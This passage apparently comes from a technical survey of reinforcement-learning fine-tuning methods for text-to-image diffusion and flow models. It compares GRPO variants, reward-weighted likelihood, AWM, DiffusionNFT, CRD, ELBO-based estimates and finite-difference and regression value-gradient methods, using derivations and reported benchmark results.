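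For the step that lands at t = 0.5, the zeroth-order estimate had mean 2 and variance 116 with random completions. With deterministic completions, it has mean 2.83 and variance 16, so it needs about a fourteenth as many samples for the same relative precision. But the mean has changed because the estimate now measures how the reward varies along deterministic paths, not the slope of the average reward over random completions. Lee and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that removing noise from the other steps improves the estimate partly by changing the problem.

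BranchGRPO splits the rollout repeatedly, forming a tree whose leaves are the final images. Suppose a 20-step sampler splits in two after steps 4, 8, 12 and 16. It produces 16 images with 4 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 124 network evaluations, where 16 separate rollouts would need 320. Comparing the branches below each split also gives each split its own advantage. Liu, He and Li report that BranchGRPO improved alignment scores by 16% over DanceGRPO and cut training time by 55%, and that a hybrid version was 4.7 times faster. Images from one tree are less varied because they share their starting noise and early steps, and with a fixed budget, using more branches per tree means sampling fewer starting noises.

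### Clipping ratios of very different sizes

Ratios between high-dimensional Gaussians are sensitive to small changes. Let Δ = (μ_θ − μ_old)/σ_t be the change in a step's mean, measured in units of its noise. Then

log ρ_t = Δ·ε_t − ‖Δ‖²/2.

For stored rollouts, the log ratio has mean −‖Δ‖²/2 and standard deviation ‖Δ‖. If each of the mean's 16,384 coordinates moves by 1% of the noise's standard deviation, ‖Δ‖ is 1.28 and only 26% of the ratios exceed 1. The upper limit 1+δ, which should stop training from pushing good samples too far, then rarely applies. The same change in the mean also gives a larger Δ at steps where σ_t is small, so one clip range can be too strict for late steps and too loose for early ones. Gupta and colleagues used a narrow range, with δ = 0.0001.

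GRPO-Guard normalises the ratios so that clipping works properly. It removes the term −‖Δ‖²/2 to centre the log-ratio on zero, and rescales the rest by the noise size to make the steps comparable. In Lee and colleagues' framework, the removed term pulls the new sampler towards the old one for images with a positive advantage, so GRPO-Guard gives up this restraint to improve clipping.

### Training with noise and sampling without it

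Developers usually train with a stochastic sampler and then generate images with a deterministic one, which is faster. The two are interchangeable for a pretrained model because its network has learned the score of the distribution it samples from. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains why fine-tuning can break this equivalence. The reward objective depends only on the final images from the training sampler, so the network's output need not remain a score at intermediate steps.

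Suppose that, in the one-dimensional example, fine-tuning subtracts a constant g from the velocity at every noise level. The average finished sample then moves by 1.25g under the deterministic sampler, by 1.33g with Flow-GRPO's noise at a = 0.7, and by 1.57g under the memoryless schedule, so the same network generates a different distribution with each sampler. As Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved, training to the optimum under the memoryless schedule would avoid this difference, because the optimal change there is a change of score.

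In practice, the difference between sampling with and without noise seems small. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with DDPO and measured both samplers during training. After 1,400 steps, PickScore had risen from 20.82 to 22.42 with noise and from 20.73 to 22.32 without it. They conclude that the gaps consistently narrow over training. This is true of ImageReward, which they did not train on, where the gap fell from 0.16 to 0.02. But the PickScore gap started at about 0.09, rose to 0.18 and ended at 0.10. A gap existed before fine-tuning, so part of it must come from the finite number of steps or from errors in the pretrained score function. At step 1,476 the model collapsed, and PickScore fell to 18.92 with noise and 17.04 without. The deterministic sampler did worse throughout this experiment, but when they fine-tuned FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, it did better than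 the mixed sampler used in training.

They also varied the training noise, where 1.0 is the standard level for diffusion models. After 200 training steps on ImageReward, deterministic sampling scored 0.84 with a noise level of 1.0, 0.92 with 1.2 and 0.77 with 1.5. For PickScore, the three results were within 0.07 of each other. A little extra noise may therefore help exploration, but the best amount depends on the reward.

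### Where bias enters

The basic policy gradient is unbiased, but the methods used in practice deliberately accept some bias to make training more stable. Clipping introduces bias because it sets the gradient contribution of some steps to zero, and does so more often at some noise levels and rewards than at others.

Reusing rollouts adds a further bias. The ratio for one step corrects for the change in how x_{t−1} is drawn from x_t, but x_t and everything after x_{t−1} still came from the old sampler. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all steps, but this product quickly becomes too noisy. If ‖Δ‖ is 0.3 at every step, the effective sample size is 91% of the actual number of rollouts for one step, 41% for a product over 10 steps and 1% for 50. PPO leaves this error uncorrected but keeps it small by discarding rollouts after a few updates. *OP-GRPO* (2026) keeps useful older rollouts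 for longer and uses importance sampling to correct the mismatch, so it depends more heavily on these ratios.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective. For a pass-or-fail reward, a prompt with success rate p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so a prompt that succeeds 2% of the time gets 3.6 times the weight of one that succeeds half the time. With large groups, training maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. This may be desirable, since it favours hard prompts. Dividing the reward by the standard deviation also has the same effect as multiplying the KL strength α by it, so the KL penalty on a prompt weakens relative to the original reward as its images' rewards become more similar. When the scores in a group are nearly equal, tiny errors in the reward model produce advantages as large as those in other groups.

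The usual treatment of the KL penalty causes one more error. The objectives printed for Flow-GRPO and *AdaGRPO* subtract each step's own KL cost but compute the advantage from the final reward alone. The reward-to-go should also subtract the KL costs of later steps. For example, suppose a two-step sampler starts at 0 and adds noise of variance α at each step, with the reward −(x_0 − 2)²/2. The correct solution shifts the sample by 0.67 on average at each step. Without the later costs, the early step shifts it by only 0.4 and the late step by 0.8. The final reward depends less on the early step because the late step compensates for much of its shortfall, and the early step's advantage omits the KL cost of that compensation.

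## Reward-weighted maximum likelihood

Reward-weighted maximum likelihood turns fine-tuning into supervised learning. It trains the generator to reproduce sampled steps, weighting each step based on its final reward, with nearly the same loss as in pretraining.

### Deriving the weighted loss

For a given x_t, the best model step is the one that minimises KL(p_opt ‖ p_θ), which means maximising the average of log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) over draws from p_opt. We cannot sample p_opt directly, but it is the reference step reweighted by exp(v_{t−1}/α). We can therefore draw from the reference step and weight each draw:

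maximise E_ref[exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)].

The normaliser exp(v_t(x_t)/α) drops out because it is the same for every x_{t−1}.

The next step removes the value function. By the exponential-average identity, exp(v_{t−1}/α) is the average of exp(r(x_0)/α) over the reference model's completions from x_{t−1}. A single completion gives an unbiased estimate of this average, and the objective is linear in the weight, so the substitution causes no bias:

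maximise E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/α) log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)].

Unlike soft Q-learning, this requires no logarithm of a noisy average. There is also no value network to fit and no reward to differentiate.

Finally, the log-density of a Gaussian step is a negative squared distance, so training minimises

exp(r(x_0)/α) ‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, t)‖² / (2σ_t²).

The solution moves the reference mean by σ_t times the weighted average of the noise the sampler drew. In the one-dimensional example, the step that lands at t = 0.5 has mean 0 and variance 0.02, and this formula gives the exact shift of 0.065.

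Uehara and colleagues note how closely this resembles a reward-weighted pretraining loss. Yang and colleagues prove that one can use the pretraining loss itself and ignore the sampler's path. An average over the tilted target equals an average over reference samples with weights exp(r/α)/Z. One can therefore take finished samples from the reference model, add fresh noise to them, and train the usual denoiser with those weights. For a flow model the loss is

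exp(r(x_0)/α) ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (ε − x_0)‖², with x_t = (1−t)x_0 + tε.

This is reward-weighted flow matching. It needs only finished samples, so a fast deterministic sampler can produce them.

The KL divergence in this derivation runs from the target to the model, the reverse of the one in the KL-penalised objective. Both objectives have the same solution if the network can represent the tilted target. If it cannot, weighted likelihood tends to cover all the good outcomes, while the KL-penalised objective may concentrate on a few.

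### Completions from the reference model

In the step-by-step version, as in value regression, the state x_t can come from any sampler, but the step to x_{t−1} and everything after it must come from the reference model, even though the fine-tuned model already produces better samples. In the one-dimensional example at t = 0.5 and x_t = 0, reference completions give the correct slope of 1/3. If the optimal sampler completes the rollouts instead, the same formula gives 0.03, because that sampler reaches a high reward from almost any state. Training an early step on these completions would barely change it.

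For every t, the algorithm by Uehara and colleagues generates a path down to x_t with the current model and finishes it with the reference model. As printed, it draws a new path for each t, so 50 steps would need 50 × 50 = 2,500 network calls. Sharing one current-model path across all t reduces the total to about 1,300, with 49 calls for the shared path and 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 for the completions. A PPO trajectory takes 50 calls.

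Two other methods meet the condition with less compute. The first switches from the current model to the reference model once, at a random step, and trains on every step after the switch. This takes only 50 model calls, but the earliest steps rarely come after the switch, so they are rarely trained. The second uses the reference model for the whole path, which makes every step usable and allows the same rollouts to be reused throughout training, but the reference model must then produce high-reward samples by chance.

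### How the weights degenerate

When α is small, sampling from the reference model rarely produces the samples that receive large weights. For weights w_i, the effective sample size is (Σw_i)²/Σw_i². In the one-dimensional example with α = 0.1, 1,000 samples from the reference model have an effective sample size of about 74, or 7.4%. If each sample instead has ten such coordinates, all independent, and their rewards add up, the fraction falls to 0.074^10, about 5 in 10^12, so one sample would have nearly all the weight in any realistic batch.

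Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) prove in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that an estimate that reweights samples from one distribution to represent another requires about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution, up to a factor that depends on how much the log of the density ratio varies. In the example, one coordinate has a KL divergence of 2.4 and needs about 11 samples, while ten coordinates have a divergence of 24 and need about 26 billion. An image target with a KL divergence of 10 would need about 22,000 samples, and one with a divergence of 20 about 490 million.

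Lowering α makes the problem worse. In one coordinate, the effective fraction is 44% at α = 1, 7.4% at α = 0.1 and 2.0% at α = 0.01. As α approaches zero, all the weight goes to the best sample in the batch, and the generator learns to copy it. The weights are undefined at α = 0, whereas PPO can still run by omitting its KL penalty. Uehara and colleagues therefore recommend reward-weighted likelihood mainly for rewards learned from limited data, where staying close to the reference model protects against errors in the reward.

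### Repeating a gentle reweighting

Most practical versions sample from the current model and repeat. If p_k is the generator after k rounds, the next round aims at p_k exp(r/α) after normalisation. After k rounds the target is proportional to

p_ref(x) exp(k r(x)/α),

so the effective KL strength has fallen to α/k. Without a further penalty, the generator keeps moving towards the highest reward, and the number of rounds takes over the role of α.

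Training in many rounds with a larger α solves much of the weight problem. A hundred rounds with α = 10 have the same target as one round with α = 0.1. In the ten-coordinate example, the effective sample size in the first round with α = 10 is 71% of the number of samples, and later rounds do better. Each extra round pushes the target further toward high reward, so the developer has to stop at the right time or add an anchor to the original model. For flow models, *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's probability has to move to match another's.

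Yang and colleagues also sample from the current model in their experiments, although their theorem assumes samples from the pretrained model. They generate one image for each of 64 prompts and take two gradient steps before sampling again. Their polynomial weights correspond to a penalty other than KL. With the published settings, the weight is (1 + r − b)^2000, where b is the average reward of the first batch. On the usual HPSv2 scale, an image that scores 0.01 above b gets about 440 million times the weight of an image at b. They describe earlier methods as using the reward itself as the weight, in which case an image scoring 0.28 would count only 4% more than one scoring 0.27.

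Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned with LoRA on this weighted loss had a higher HPSv2 score than the pretrained model on 61% of test prompts, compared with 90% for PPO. With the paper's own add-on network, the rates were 68% for the weighted loss and 70% for PPO. The two methods used different KL strengths and somewhat different training lengths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The steep weights may have hurt the weighted version, since a few images would dominate most batches. With one image per prompt, images for prompts that tend to score well also get more weight.

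### Learning from bad samples

Weights of exp(r/α) are always positive, so the generator imitates even its bad samples a little. Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), which Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, introduced, replaces the exponential with the advantage A, which is negative for below-average images. For each prompt, AWM generates 24 images and computes their advantages as GRPO does, except that it can divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It adds fresh noise to each image several times and takes a gradient step on

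A ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (ε − x_0)‖² + β ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)‖²,

with the same time weight on both terms. The first term pulls the velocity towards good images and away from bad ones. The second is a KL penalty.

This approximates exponential weighting when the images come from the reference model. In that case, v_ref is the average of ε − x_0 given x_t, so the penalty has the same average gradient as β‖v_θ − (ε − x_0)‖². Each image then has a total weight of β + A, which is proportional to 1 + A/β, the first-order approximation of exp(A/β).

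The approximation fails for very bad images. In the one-dimensional example with β = 1, about 15% of reference samples get a negative total weight. At low noise levels, where x_t almost determines the image, the loss around such a sample has no minimum, and training to convergence would push the velocity away without limit. AWM avoids this by taking only one gradient step per batch. In the main experiments, its "reference" is a moving average of recent model parameters, so the penalty slows the model's drift but does not tie it to the pretrained generator, and AWM has no fixed tilted target.

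Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, use bad samples in a loss that always has a minimum. DiffusionNFT converts each image's reward into a number q between 0 and 1. It subtracts the group average, divides by a scale, clips the result to [−1, 1], and maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is

q ‖v_plus − (ε − x_0)‖² + (1−q) ‖v_minus − (ε − x_0)‖²,

where v_plus = (1−β)v_old + βv_θ and v_minus = (1+β)v_old − βv_θ. A good image pulls v_plus towards itself. A bad image pulls v_minus towards itself, which moves v_θ in the opposite direction. When the squares are multiplied out, the coefficient of ‖v_θ − v_old‖² is β² for every image, so the loss cannot fall without limit.

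With unlimited data, the best velocity is

v_old + (1/β) E[(2q−1)(ε − x_0 − v_old) | x_t].

Since 2q − 1 is the clipped, normalised reward, this is also AWM's update to first order. The conditional average equals −t/(1−t) times the gradient of the expected value of 2q − 1 given x_t, so both methods move the sampler along the gradient of a hard value function without computing it. The tilted target requires the soft value function instead, but the two nearly agree when each round changes the generator only slightly.

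When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative term, which is the one for bad images, the reward collapsed almost at once. The positive term, for good images, has its minimum in the same direction, so a change of target does not explain the collapse. The cause may be noise in the gradient. Without the negative term, each image's contribution is multiplied by q instead of 2q − 1, so even average images add noise. If q is 0.25 for half the images and 0.75 for the rest, and the reward is only weakly related to the noise, the positive term alone needs about five times as many samples for the same relative precision. The negative term thus acts like a baseline in a policy gradient.

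DiffusionNFT generates its images with v_old, whose weights gradually follow those of v_θ. Copying the new weights after every round sped up early progress but led to collapse, while updating v_old too slowly delayed learning. Zheng and colleagues therefore start with fast updates and slow them down during training. They report that DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because it was measured without classifier-free guidance, which raises the original model's score to 0.63. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

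### Clean and noisy targets

Xue and colleagues explain the speed of AWM by analysing what Flow-GRPO and DDPO fit. These methods increase the probability of a sampled step from x_t to a slightly cleaner state x_s. Under ideal conditions, this amounts to training a denoiser with x_s as the target instead of the clean image x_0. Both targets lead to the same average update, but the noisy target adds the following variance to each coordinate of the score:

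κ = (1−t)² s² / (t² (t²(1−s)² − s²(1−t)²)).

In the one-dimensional example at t = 0.5, the clean target has variance 2. A step of size 0.02 ends at s = 0.48 and gives κ = 23, so the total variance is 12.5 times that of the clean target. With a step of size 0.1, κ is 3.2 and the ratio is 2.6.

Whole training runs differ by less than these ratios. For small steps, κ is inversely proportional to the step size, but a path with smaller steps also has more of them. Averaging over all the steps in a rollout removes much of the extra noise, whereas AWM uses only six noise draws per image. The proof also requires the network's output to be the score of the images it generates, which policy-gradient fine-tuning does not guarantee. In pretraining experiments by Xue and colleagues on two small image datasets, noisy targets produced worse images for the same amount of training.

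Their fine-tuning results show a large speed-up, in GPU-hours:

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 89% in 416 | 92% in 22 | 19 times |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 | 23.11 in 28 | 35 times |
| FLUX, text accuracy | 95% in 344 | 95% in 40 | 8.5 times |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 | 23.08 in 50 | 6.8 times |

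On GenEval, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 about 16.5 times faster and eventually reached 0.985. Lower variance is one possible reason for the speedup, but AWM also generated images without classifier-free guidance, which roughly halves the network evaluations, and used a more advanced sampler with 14 steps. Its settings also mattered, since an earlier configuration took 91 GPU-hours to reach a PickScore of 23.02 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, more than three times as long as the final one.

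### Matching differences in reward

A further option is to train the generator until its probabilities agree with the rewards. The formula for the tilted target can be rearranged to

r(x) = α log(p_tilt(x)/p_ref(x)) + α log Z.

The unknown Z differs for each prompt. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes it by comparing images for the same prompt. Subtracting the group average from both sides cancels log Z. The average can be weighted, as long as the weights add up to 1.

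Suppose three images score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and α = 0.5. Their rewards differ from the average by 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, so their log density ratios should differ from the average ratio by 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) minimises the squared error between the actual differences and these targets. Once an image reaches its target, the loss stops raising its probability, whereas an advantage-weighted loss would continue to raise it.

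The density ratio is intractable, so CRD estimates its logarithm by how much better the new model denoises the image than the old one:

‖v_old(x_t, t) − (ε − x_0)‖² − ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (ε − x_0)‖².

The algorithm draws one noise level and one noise sample per image, which makes the estimate noisy. Squaring a noisy estimate adds its variance to the loss. Since the variance is zero when v_θ = v_old, this biases training towards small changes.

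CRD compares the current model with a recent copy, so it can drift as the other repeated methods do. Zhu and colleagues limit this drift with a separate KL penalty towards the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance. They generate images without guidance to save time, so the penalty also trains the model to imitate the guided one. The penalty is weaker early in training and stronger once rewards are high, when over-optimisation is more likely. A third copy of the weights generates the images, so the copy in the density ratio can lag further behind the current model. This lag helps because the ratio contains little information when the two models are almost identical. The paper reports fast convergence on GenEval and text rendering, with less over-optimisation on preference scores not used in training.

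### The likelihood estimate or the sampler?

AWM and CRD use the denoising loss in place of the log-likelihood of a finished image. The justification is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-likelihood. For a flow model, the ELBO is the negative of the denoising loss weighted by (1−t)/t at each time t, up to a constant.

In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare this estimate with the sum of step log-densities that Flow-GRPO uses. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and also varied the sampler and the policy-gradient loss. The table shows the results for a plain policy gradient with a baseline and no clipping.

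| Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling steps | stochastic | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.83 |
| Sampling steps | stochastic, with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 1.15 |
| ELBO | stochastic | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.75 |
| ELBO | deterministic | 0.96 | 22.77 | 1.19 |

The final scores only partly support their conclusion that the ELBO is the main reason for better performance. With a stochastic sampler and no guidance, the ELBO did slightly worse on GenEval and ImageReward. It reduced the number of training prompts needed to reach 0.95, but most of the saving in computing time depended on the sampler. With a stochastic sampler, training with the ELBO was 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO. This rose to 4.68 times with a deterministic sampler, which needed 10 steps instead of about 40. The ELBO's main practical benefit is that it allows the deterministic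 sampler, which can't be used with sampling-step likelihoods.

Choi and colleagues also found that the choice of loss mattered little. With the ELBO and a deterministic sampler, four losses, including GRPO with clipping, scored between 0.94 and 0.96. With a stochastic sampler, the three losses they tested scored between 0.90 and 0.96. Their preferred loss penalises the KL divergence from both the pretrained model and the previous one. If each round minimised this loss exactly, the model would converge to the tilted target over repeated rounds, because the penalty for leaving the previous model disappears once the model stops changing. Training with this loss reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in about 90 GPU-hours, half the time DiffusionNFT took.

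The ELBO has its own bias when the images come from a deterministic sampler. If we again subtract a small constant g from every velocity in the one-dimensional example, the average reward under that sampler rises by 2.5g. A policy gradient based on the ELBO puts the rise at 3.1g, which is the value for the memoryless schedule. The bias is harmless here because the gradient has the right sign and is only 26% too large. But in diffusion language models, *GDSD* (2026) finds that bias from the ELBO can make training collapse.

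In practice, most of these methods abandon the ELBO's time weight, although their loss is then no longer a bound on the likelihood. Xue and colleagues got better results with a weight of 1 or t than with (1−t)/t, which Choi and colleagues found unstable. DiffusionNFT collapsed with a weight of 1−t. All three results are evidence against emphasising nearly clean states.

The rankings also depend on who runs the comparison. In tests by Choi and colleagues, AWM scored 0.89 on GenEval and 80% on text accuracy, far below the 0.985 and 96% reported in its own paper. DiffusionNFT scored 0.95 on GenEval in the same tests, compared with 0.98 in its own paper.

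## Estimating value gradients from sampled rewards

Policy gradients and reward-weighted likelihood turn rewards directly into weight updates. Another approach estimates the value gradient by running the sampler several times and comparing the resulting rewards. Like backpropagation, this gives a direction to push each intermediate state, but it doesn't require a differentiable reward or a fitted value network.

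### The path-integral formula

The optimal step shifts the reference mean by σ_t times a weighted average of the noise, and for small steps the same shift equals σ_t²∇v/α. Equating the two gives

∇v ≈ (α/σ_t) E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/α) ε_t | x_t] / E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t].

To use the formula, one runs the reference model many times from x_t and records the first noise draw and final reward of each rollout. The formula contains no derivative because Stein's identity replaces the slope with a product of values and noise. It comes from control theory, where *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* describes it as averaging the initial noise directions, weighted by their success. Reward-weighted maximum likelihood trains a network on the same average. Path-integral guidance instead recomputes the average at every sampling step and leaves the network unchanged.

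In the one-dimensional example with α = 0.1, the correct weighted average of the noise is 0.46 for the step that lands at t = 0.5 with mean 0 and variance 0.02. Estimating this average to within 10% takes about 16,000 rollouts. A 50-step sampler that used this many at every step would need about 20 million network evaluations to produce one sample. With ten such coordinates whose rewards add up, a single step would need about 10^18 rollouts.

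A larger α evens out the weights, but dimension remains a problem because the average of K noise vectors lies in the space those vectors span. With 24 rollouts and the 16,384 coordinates of a Stable Diffusion state, even the best direction in that space typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the true gradient.

*Path Integral Control and State Dependent Feedback* (2014) reduces the variance by sampling from a process that is already partly steered and correcting the weights to compensate. As the steering approaches the optimum, the weights become equal. About 470 rollouts would then be enough in the example, but only with a nearly optimal sampler to begin with. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) applies the formula to a generator's starting noise and replaces the exponential with a linear approximation, which is accurate when α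 is large compared with the range of rewards. With this approximation, the formula reduces to the ordinary zeroth-order estimate.

### Replacing the noise with the finished image

The noise from one small step has little influence on the reward, so it is a poor indicator of which direction was good. The finished image is a better one. Suppose x_t has the same relation to x_0 as in pretraining, as it does under the memoryless schedule. Bayes' rule then gives the gradient of the hard value function V_t as

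∇V_t(x_t) = ((1−t)/t²) Cov(x_0, r(x_0) | x_t).

If completions further in some direction tend to score higher, V_t rises in that direction. In the one-dimensional example at t = 0.5, the slope estimate from one finished sample has variance 9.25, compared with 116 for the estimate from one step's noise.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* to connect methods that look unrelated. They derive a single policy gradient in which the value gradient is the unknown term. Flow-GRPO estimates it from the step's noise, while AWM and DiffusionNFT estimate it from the finished image. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, using four prompts with 128 rollouts each, the noise-based estimate had 13.8 times the variance of the image-based one. The reference gradient came from the same rollouts, so the test could miss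 an error common to all the estimates.

They also averaged over the other images generated for the same prompt, giving more weight to images that could plausibly have produced x_t. This lowered the variance by another 67.5%. In training, however, these weights changed abruptly from step to step, so the researchers used a wider weighting, which is smoother but biased.

Xu and colleagues attribute the speed advantage of AWM and DiffusionNFT to lower variance, but their experiments support only part of this explanation. Training with the image-based estimate and the time weights from the derivation became unstable and failed. It converged quickly only with AWM's time weights, which prevent updates from growing without limit near the clean end. Adding the multi-image average to DiffusionNFT without its usual stabilising penalty made training steadier but lowered the reward. When this version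 also used new time weights, it reached a PickScore of 23.52 in 60 GPU-hours, while the original DiffusionNFT reached 23.38 in 160.

### Comparing two nearby images

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) estimates a direction of higher reward from just two images. The method, FDFO, starts both images from the same noise and adds a little fresh noise along each sampling path, so that they share a layout but differ in detail. It then multiplies the difference in reward, ΔR, by the difference between the images, Δx, which gives a vector that always points from the worse image to the better one. FDFO divides this vector by the mean square of Δx and trains the model to shift its velocity in that direction at every step of both paths.

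To see what this estimates, suppose the two paths differ only by a small Gaussian perturbation with variance s² at one state. Let J be the Jacobian of the rest of the path. The average of ΔRΔx is then approximately

s² J Jᵀ ∇R̃,

where R̃ is the reward averaged over nearby images. This averaging smooths out jumps, so the gradient exists even for a discontinuous reward. The factor Jᵀ∇R̃ is the gradient that backpropagation would give for the smoothed reward, and the extra J distorts it. The update still raises the smoothed reward as long as J never turns a direction by more than 90 degrees. McAllister and colleagues argue that this is approximately true of diffusion models because each small step has the property. A product of many such steps need not have it, so the argument is not a guarantee.

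Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was fine-tuned on a reward that combines PickScore with a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image matches its prompt. The table shows prompt alignment on a separate benchmark, OneIG-Bench.

| Method | After 200 epochs | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Flow-GRPO with FDFO's sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| FDFO | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| FDFO using the true reward gradient | 81.47 | 83.73 |

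FDFO's sampler removes slightly too much noise at each step, then adds fresh noise to return the image to the noise level the network expects. This sampler alone accounts for about half of the gain after 200 epochs and about 70% of the gain in the highest score. On this task, replacing ΔRΔx, which needs only reward values, with the exact gradient of the reward model brought no improvement.

FDFO reached a given reward 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO when both used 40 sampling steps, and 5 times faster when both used 10. It needs so few comparisons that one of the researchers could replace the reward model by judging 3,200 pairs of images, which took about four hours.

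### Fitting a slope to many images

Wang and Pang (2026), in *DiffusionRVGE*, combine many image differences through regression. One update works as follows:

1. The current model generates a set of finished images for each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. For each path to be trained, the method picks a central image and a central reward and subtracts them from the others. This gives image differences d_j and reward differences b_j.
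3. It divides both d_j and b_j by the length of d_j, so that large differences do not dominate.
4. It fits a slope u by ridge regression, minimising Σ_j (b_j/‖d_j‖ − u·d_j/‖d_j‖)² + 0.3‖u‖². The penalty on u keeps the solution stable when there are far fewer images than coordinates.
5. It trains the velocity at the path's noisy states to bend towards u, with more weight at noisier steps.

The fit takes little compute because it only requires solving a system with one equation per image difference, at most 23 in the published settings. The gradient passes through one velocity evaluation at a time.

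With a single image difference, the regression gives FDFO's update up to a constant factor, and with several it also accounts for their overlap. Suppose the reward depends only on brightness. One image difference raises brightness by 1, another raises both brightness and contrast by 1, and each raises the reward by 1. Adding the two FDFO updates gives a direction with a brightness-to-contrast ratio of three to one. Regression without a penalty attributes the whole effect to brightness, and with the penalty of 0.3 the ratio is about six to one.

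Wang and Pang fit finished images instead of noisy states because images vary in fewer meaningful ways. Their idealised model assumes a linear reward, clean data that fill only k of the d dimensions, and n independent differences between samples. The fit can recover only the part of the true gradient that lies in the span of these differences. Differences between noisy states point in all d dimensions, so the squared cosine between the fitted direction and the true gradient averages n/d. Denoising removes the irrelevant dimensions and raises this average to n/k. With n = 22, d = 16,384 and k = 1,000, the typical cosine would rise from 0.04 to 0.15.

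On a partly trained model, the cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the PickScore gradient backpropagated through the deterministic sampler was 0.009 for noisy states and 0.107 for clean images. Even the clean-image estimate is about 84 degrees from the backpropagated gradient, so an individual update is still mostly error. Training can still succeed because all images update the same weights, and errors that differ between images partly cancel.

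### What the fitted direction is

If the finished images were completions of x_t, the fitted slope with unlimited data and no penalty would be the covariance of image and reward divided by the covariance of the images. Multiplied by (1−t)/t², this is the hard value gradient rescaled by the inverse covariance. It never points against the hard value gradient, but it can point in a different direction. In the one-dimensional example at x_t = 0 with α = 0.1, the fitted slope compares with the two value gradients as follows:

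| Noise level t | Fitted slope u | Hard value gradient | Soft value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.20 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The fitted slope describes how the reward changes with the finished sample, so it does not shrink when x_t has little influence on that sample. It also lacks the exponential weighting of the soft value gradient, so training on it is not designed to reach the tilted target. Wang and Pang prove that a related sampler reaches that target, but their proof requires extra noise, exact scores and an approximation error that vanishes near the clean end. Their experiments use no KL penalty.

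In practice, the images are not random completions of x_t either. For some rewards, they come from different starting noises, and the method uses the same slope at every step of a path. That slope is a linear summary of what raises the reward for the prompt, so it is less specific than a value gradient.

### Smooth and discrete rewards

For PickScore, which varies smoothly, DiffusionRVGE adds a little noise along one path, completes each intermediate state without noise, and compares the resulting images. A 10-step path takes about 55 network evaluations instead of 10, but the images are close enough together for a straight line to fit well. Using images from independent starting noises instead gave a PickScore of 23.18 after 112 GPU-hours, compared with 23.78 for the single-path method.

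GenEval needs the opposite treatment because nearby images often have identical scores, which makes the fitted slope zero. With the noise level used for PickScore, the GenEval score collapsed to about 0.30. Independent starting noises gave 0.92 after 28 GPU-hours, while the best nearby-image setting gave 0.85. Text accuracy lies in between because it gives partial credit, and both kinds of rollout reached 0.97 on it.

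For GenEval, the method trains on only the six worst of the 24 images for each prompt, although the other images still contribute to the fit. After 28 GPU-hours, training on the six worst scored 0.92, compared with 0.87 for six random images and 0.86 for all 24. After 10 GPU-hours, the six worst and six random images both gave 0.81 and all 24 gave 0.72, so the early advantage came from updates that took less compute, not from the choice of images.

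Wang and Pang trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward separately and compared the GPU-hours needed to reach the same score on identical hardware.

| Reward | Target score | DiffusionNFT | DiffusionRVGE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 23.20 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 2.1 times |
| PickScore | 23.50 | 98.5 | 38.2 | 2.6 times |
| Text accuracy | 0.80 | 14.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 times |
| Text accuracy | 0.95 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 6.2 times |
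| GenEval | 0.80 | 30.3 | 11.5 | 2.6 times |
| GenEval | 0.90 | 102.0 | 22.8 | 4.5 times |

FDFO took 109.3 GPU-hours to reach a PickScore of 23.20. The text-accuracy speed-ups warrant some caution because the model trained only on that reward often replaced the requested scene with large letters on a flat background.

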